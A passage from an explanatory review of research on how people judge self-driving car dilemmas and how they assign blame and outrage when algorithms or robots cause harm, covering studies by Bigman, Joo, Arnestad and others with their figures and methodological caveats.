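Paulo and colleagues tested these three rules on 102 people, who each answered nine questions that paired a man with a woman, a doctor with a homeless person, or a child with an elderly person. In each question, they could favor either person or choose one of the rules. They chose the rule 76.1 percent of the time when it was to stay on course, 67.0 percent when it was to pick at random and 61.1 percent when it was to alternate. Some people may choose staying on course because they dislike actively killing, even if they don't care about impartiality,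 but that can't explain why people usually chose the other two rules as well.

The table sets these results beside the earlier ones. The last two columns give the share of people who chose to ignore the feature.

| Feature | Moral Machine choices | Most common slider answer | Bigman and Gray, second study | Paulo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Weakly for women | Equal | 92.6% | 89.5% |
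| Fitness | Weakly for the fit | Equal | 88.8% | Not asked |
| Status | For high status | Equal | 84.7% | 73.5% |
| Age | Strongly for the young | For the young | 61.1% | 41.2% |
| Lawfulness | Strongly for the lawful | For the lawful | Under 47% | Not asked |

In Bigman's own later study, 58.8 percent of participants wanted to save the child, which supports Awad and colleagues' finding on age. Paulo and colleagues think the framing may explain the change, because their participants had to accept a specific rule for deciding who dies instead of a general promise of equal treatment. The sample was also small. Still, support for ignoring age has fallen each time researchers have stated the consequences of the equal option more explicitly, and it would now be hard to maintain that most people want cars to ignore age.

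Other researchers have let participants leave the choice to chance. Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, asked 389 Americans about an empty self-driving car that must kill either one pedestrian or two. Most (67.6 percent) would save the two, but 30.6 percent would let chance decide, even though that raises the expected number of deaths. So although Bigman and Gray agree with the Moral Machine that people prefer to save more lives, that preference is not universal when people have another option. Rafiee (2025), in *Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, also gave Australians a random option. Rafiee left out dilemmas about age on the ground that age discrimination is as arbitrary as racial discrimination, which assumes an answer to the question on which the other studies disagree.

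Meanwhile the forced choices have found a new use. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put up to 10,000 such dilemmas to each of a range of language models and compared the models' nine preferences with those of the original human users. They measured alignment with people as

distance = √[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₉ − *h*₉)²]

where *m* is the model's preference on a feature, *h* is the human one, and a smaller distance means closer agreement. A model that ignored status would have a preference of zero on that feature, and would lose marks for differing from the human users. Yet when those users had sliders to adjust, zero was their own most common answer.

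## Responsibility, outrage and blame when machines do harm

When a machine hurts someone, people look for someone to blame, whether the machine, its user, its programmers or the company that sold it. Bigman first wrote about this choice in *Holding Robots Responsible*, a short 2019 paper with Waytz, Gray and the computer scientist Ron Alterovitz.

### When people hold a robot responsible

Engineers call a robot autonomous if it can work in a changing environment for long periods without human control. Bigman and colleagues argued that ordinary people instead judge autonomy by the mental abilities a robot seems to have. They named five things that should make people hold a robot more responsible for harm: situation awareness, intentionality, free will, human likeness and the potential to cause harm.

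Situation awareness means understanding what is morally at stake. People don't hold a young child responsible for shooting someone if the child doesn't know that guns are dangerous. Robots can't appreciate suffering, but they can tell a pedestrian from a lamp post. People should therefore blame the delivery robot more if it identified the pedestrian as a person than if it mistook her for a bin.

In this paper, intentionality means believing that an action will have a certain outcome. It doesn't require desire, which Bigman and colleagues thought people were unlikely to see in a robot. The delivery robot would seem more responsible if it had predicted the collision and kept going to save time.

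Free will is the ability to have done otherwise, and people see less of it in anything predictable. They are therefore likely to blame a robot that follows a fixed route less than one whose neural network makes choices that even its programmers can't foresee.

Human likeness matters because people see more mind in a machine with a face, a voice or a humanlike body. People who see suffering also look for someone who intended it, and if they can't find a person, they may attribute the intent to a corporation or a god. A broken hip should therefore make the robot's turn seem more deliberate than a bruise would, even if the robot moved in the same way.

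These were predictions, and the paper included no new experiment. The five elements also overlap, because human likeness and harm increase blame partly by making the robot seem to have more of a mind.

Bigman and colleagues also worried that companies and governments could escape responsibility by blaming their robots. They described responsibility as often zero-sum, meaning that the more people assign to whoever directly caused the harm, the less they assign to whoever gave the orders. "Increasing autonomy for robots could mean increasing absolution for their owners," they wrote. In comments published by the French-language site Pieuvre, Bigman said that people need to work out now how they will react to harm by robots, while the rules and laws are still taking shape.

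### Less outrage at a biased algorithm

A company can benefit from blaming its machine even if nobody gets very angry at the machine. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues based the experiments in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination* (online 2022, print 2023) on a real case. A program Amazon had built to screen job applications marked down those that mentioned women's colleges or phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon scrapped the program and said it had never used it.

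In the fictional version, a software company called AeonTech gets many applications from women for engineering jobs but hires almost none of them. An audit traces the problem to the first stage of hiring, where either an HR specialist or a self-learning algorithm called SigmaEvalu8 rates each applicant from one to five stars. The ratings are systematically lower for women, and the hiring committee sees only the top-rated applicants.

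Bigman and colleagues predicted an "algorithmic outrage deficit", in which people would be less outraged by the algorithm than by a person because they would see less prejudiced motivation in it. There were also reasons to expect more anger at the algorithm, since it can reject far more people than one recruiter can and hiring by algorithm is still unusual. To measure perceived prejudice, they asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with statements such as "SigmaEvalu8 is sexist" or that it disliked women. In the first study, the algorithm scored 54.04 and the HR specialist 72.43. The algorithm's score is above the midpoint, so people evidently think algorithms can be prejudiced.

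The second study, with 770 people in the analysis, also measured outrage. Its questions concerned the discriminatory actions, since participants might find it odd to be angry at a program. Outrage averaged 61.10 for the algorithm and 73.40 for the human (d = 0.42). Mediation analysis, converted into points on the 100-point scale, divides the gap as follows:

−12.30 (total) = −13.10 (through perceived prejudice) + 0.80 (remainder)

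The remainder is too small to distinguish from zero, so perceived prejudice accounts statistically for the whole gap. But calling someone sexist already condemns them, so the two measures may partly record the same reaction. When Bigman and colleagues added perceived intention to the analysis, prejudice still accounted for about 10.6 points and intention for about 4.1. This supports the 2022 review's distinction between motive and intention.

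The gap in outrage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Bigman and colleagues first ran this study with 240 people and found no significant difference (p = .098, against the usual threshold of .05). They then preregistered a larger sample and recruited about 560 more people. They did the same in a later study, doubling a sample of 480 after a p-value of .115. Adding people after a nonsignificant result raises the risk of a false positive, but they disclosed both extensions, and the results survived a correction for multiple tests.

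The deficit appeared in five further experiments on race, age and gender discrimination, with effects from d = 0.26 to d = 0.80. The smallest effect came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, and is probably the best guide to how the public would react. In that sample, the deficit was clear among men but only marginal among women, the group the fictional employer had discriminated against.

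To test whether people who understand algorithms also excuse them, Bigman and colleagues asked 155 employees of five Norwegian technology firms to imagine that either a biased program or a biased person, Mr. Davie, had controlled hiring at their own company for two years. The program provoked less outrage (6.16 against 6.60 out of 7). The gap was wider among people who said they knew more about AI, but there was no reliable gap among those whose reported knowledge was below average. Among participants who read about the program, those who knew more tended to be less outraged, though this link narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .054).

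Both groups of workers were very angry, with averages above 6. They did not differ reliably in how worried they were or in how strongly they wanted the company to apologise, audit itself and try to hire more women, so a small drop in outrage doesn't necessarily mean that people demand less.

People react strongly to some kinds of harm by machines. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) contrasts the outrage deficit with Liu and Du's finding that people overreact to crashes by self-driving cars. One possible reason for the difference is that discrimination offends people largely because of the motive behind it, whereas a death on the road is shocking even if nobody intended it.

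### Testing the role of prejudice

Mediation analysis can't show that perceived prejudice causes outrage, so Bigman and colleagues tried to change perceived prejudice directly. They asked 783 people to imagine biased hiring at Amazon. One group read that the hiring program's developer was founded and run by men, was hostile to women and paid them less. Another read that the developer was founded and run by women and paid both sexes equally. A third group read about a program with no details of its developer, and a fourth read about a human recruiter. The averages below are out of 7.

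| Who discriminated | Perceived prejudice | Outrage |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiter | 5.10 | 5.85 |
| Program by sexist developers | 5.05 | 5.83 |
| Program, developers not described | 4.20 | 5.52 |
| Program by egalitarian developers | 3.79 | 4.96 |

The outrage deficit disappeared when the developers were sexist. This fits the theory, but Bigman and colleagues acknowledged that participants may simply have been angry at the developers, and that this anger affected how they saw the program. The researchers also suggested that companies could reduce public outrage by employing diverse programmers. That would help a company's reputation, but it would not help the women rejected by the program if it still discriminated.

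The next experiment left the developers out. Some of the 737 participants read that SigmaEvalu8 was like a human who forms tastes and opinions, while others read that it was a tool that computes scores. The humanlike description raised perceived prejudice from 46.42 to 59.79, but outrage was almost the same in both groups (51.83 against 52.12).

In the mediation analysis, the extra perceived prejudice seemed to increase outrage while something else reduced it by about as much. Bigman and colleagues suggested that the reduction came from people trusting and forgiving humanlike machines more. Yam and Bigman's work on service robots makes this plausible, but trust and forgiveness weren't measured in this study. The study was the cleaner test of whether perceived prejudice drives outrage, and its overall result did not match the prediction Bigman and colleagues had made.

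### What the company gains

People can be less angry about an algorithm's actions without being less angry at its owner. In another study, 458 people rated their outrage at the company AeonTech before and after learning that its screening discriminated against women. Before learning this, they were angrier at the company for using an algorithm (23.58) than for using an HR specialist (11.42). Afterwards, outrage rose to 64.50 for the algorithm and 60.15 for the specialist, and the difference was not significant.

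Outrage rose by about 41 points in the algorithm group, compared with 49 when a person had discriminated, and Bigman and colleagues took this as support for their theory. But AeonTech would have gained little, since its critics ended up at least as angry as if a person had discriminated, because many already disliked automated hiring.

When participants judged two companies side by side, they judged the one with the biased algorithm slightly less harshly. It scored 54.44 on a measure of blame, punishment and anger, against 59.74 for the one with the biased specialist. When the companies were among the best in the industry for hiring women, the one with an algorithm also received less praise, averaging 41.88 against 50.83 for the one with a specialist. Bigman and colleagues attributed both results to the algorithm's apparent lack of motive, good or bad. However, the story described the helpful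 algorithm as systematically rating women above men, which some participants may also have seen as discrimination.

The company benefited most clearly in a study of legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men in the United States and Canada that rejected female programmers were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination under Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act. They recruited only men to get the views of the group the story did not disadvantage. Support for holding the company liable averaged 49.08 out of 100 when the algorithm had discriminated and 66.58 when the specialist had (d = 0.61). Perceived prejudice accounted for about 12.9 points of the 17.5-point difference.

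Those men weren't necessarily mistaken. They had read that this kind of claim requires discriminatory intent, and an algorithm's low ratings are weaker evidence of its owner's intent than a recruiter's are. But intentional discrimination is only one kind of claim under Title VII, and the study didn't cover the others. Bigman and colleagues don't call the outrage deficit irrational. They warn that blaming the algorithm might protect a company's reputation while making discrimination seem more acceptable, and that the discrimination could then go unopposed.

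### The human who could have taken over

Blame can also shift from a company to its customers. Awad and co-authors (2020) wrote that most people agree the occupants of fully automated cars will get little or no blame for crashes, since they will have no part in the driving. A manual mode would let them drive, at least in theory. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* that people blame a human more when such a mode exists, even if the human has no time or ability to use it.

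In the first experiment reported in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10 percent more. Most wanted the manual mode, even though they had read that the autonomous system drove better.

In the next experiment, 136 Norwegians read about a car in 2035 that was safer than human drivers but swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half read that the car had only an autonomous mode, and the rest read that it also had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Participants rated the owner's responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, their own anger, and the liability of the owner and the manufacturer. They condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode. They also held the manufacturer less liable in that case, though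 still more liable than the owner. People who owned cars with some autonomous features gave similar answers.

Arnestad and colleagues found that people put more blame on a human who could have overridden the machine. They found this with a surgical robot that cut an artery, an AI radiologist that missed a tumour and a stock-picking program that lost a widow's savings.

A final experiment with 454 Americans used a story about a self-driving car that injured a child to look for the reason. A manual mode made participants more likely to think that the human had caused the accident and that it might have turned out differently if the human had acted. Both beliefs were associated with more blame for the human. Dinerstein reports that participants still blamed the human when they knew that the AI was less likely than a person to make a mistake.

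In the Norwegian crash story, the owner whose car had a manual mode had chosen to let the car drive, whereas the other owner had no such choice once in the car. Participants may have blamed the first owner for this choice as well as for missing the chance to take over. The choice is a strange thing to blame someone for, though, because the autonomous mode was safer.

Similarly, in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (2022), participants mainly blamed the driver of a partly automated car, even though they recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. A manual mode could appeal to manufacturers because customers will pay extra for it and take some of the blame for crashes.

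### Sharing blame with an AI

Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) directly tested the worry from 2019 that a machine with an apparent mind will draw blame away from its owner, which the outrage and manual mode studies did not. Joo begins with a real case from Stanford's medical centre in 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians got a place in the first round of COVID-19 vaccinations. The centre's leaders apologised and blamed "very complex algorithms". Some protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks" and held signs that read "We don't trust them".

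In Joo's first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo program labelling Black people as gorillas. They divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. Each extra point of mind they perceived in the AI, on a seven-point scale, was associated with 3.81 percentage points more responsibility for the AI and 2.95 fewer for the company.

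In the second study, Joo directly changed how much of a mind participants perceived in an AI. Some read about an AI called Tay, described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and owned a dog, while others read about the same AI without these details. Participants blamed the humanlike AI more, by about two-thirds of a point out of 7, but did not blame the company less. This time they rated each party separately, so they could blame the AI more without blaming anyone else less.

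In the third study, participants again divided 100 percent of the responsibility, this time after a video-screening AI had shown a three-year-old a violent cartoon. They assigned more to the AI and less to the company when the AI had a name and a personality. The shifts were small (d = 0.35 and −0.34) and significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction.

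The company received less blame only when the scoring forced participants to take blame from someone, so the result is weak evidence that responsibility is naturally zero-sum. The worry isn't baseless, though, because a court or an insurer may also have to divide a fixed sum between several parties. But even in Joo's humanlike versions, the company received more blame than the AI.

Joo's results also seem to conflict with Bigman's finding that a humanlike SigmaEvalu8 provoked no extra outrage. But Joo measured blame as a judgment of responsibility, not anger. People may decide that a machine is more at fault without feeling any angrier.

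People may hold a person more responsible for a team's mistake when the person's teammate is an AI rather than a human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies about a two-member team that processes bank loans and makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. Participants didn't know which member was at fault. In the first study, 302 people imagined being on the team and rated their own responsibility out of 100. They gave themselves 47.81 if their teammate was an AI and 40.81 if it was a human. The gaps in the other studies were larger, between about 9 and 14 points, and appeared whether people judged themselves or someone else.

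Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to perceived autonomy. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they assume that its human teammate was free to question or overrule it. Perceived autonomy mediated the effect in the second study, while perceived mind did not mediate it in the fourth. Nyilasy and colleagues compare the AI to the mechanics in Volkswagen's emissions scandal, who attracted less blame than the executives because they had acted under pressure, not because people thought they lacked minds.

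This challenges Bigman's usual explanation, but it agrees with part of the 2019 paper, which made the freedom to do otherwise a condition of blame. It also doesn't necessarily contradict Joo, whose third study described the humanlike AI as able to "make intentional decisions". That description may have made the AI seem more autonomous as well as more like a mind. A better comparison would vary autonomy and mind separately, for example with an AI that seems to think and feel but must follow instructions. Nyilasy and colleagues also did not preregister their studies, and finding no significant effect through perceived mind doesn't prove that perceived mind plays no part.
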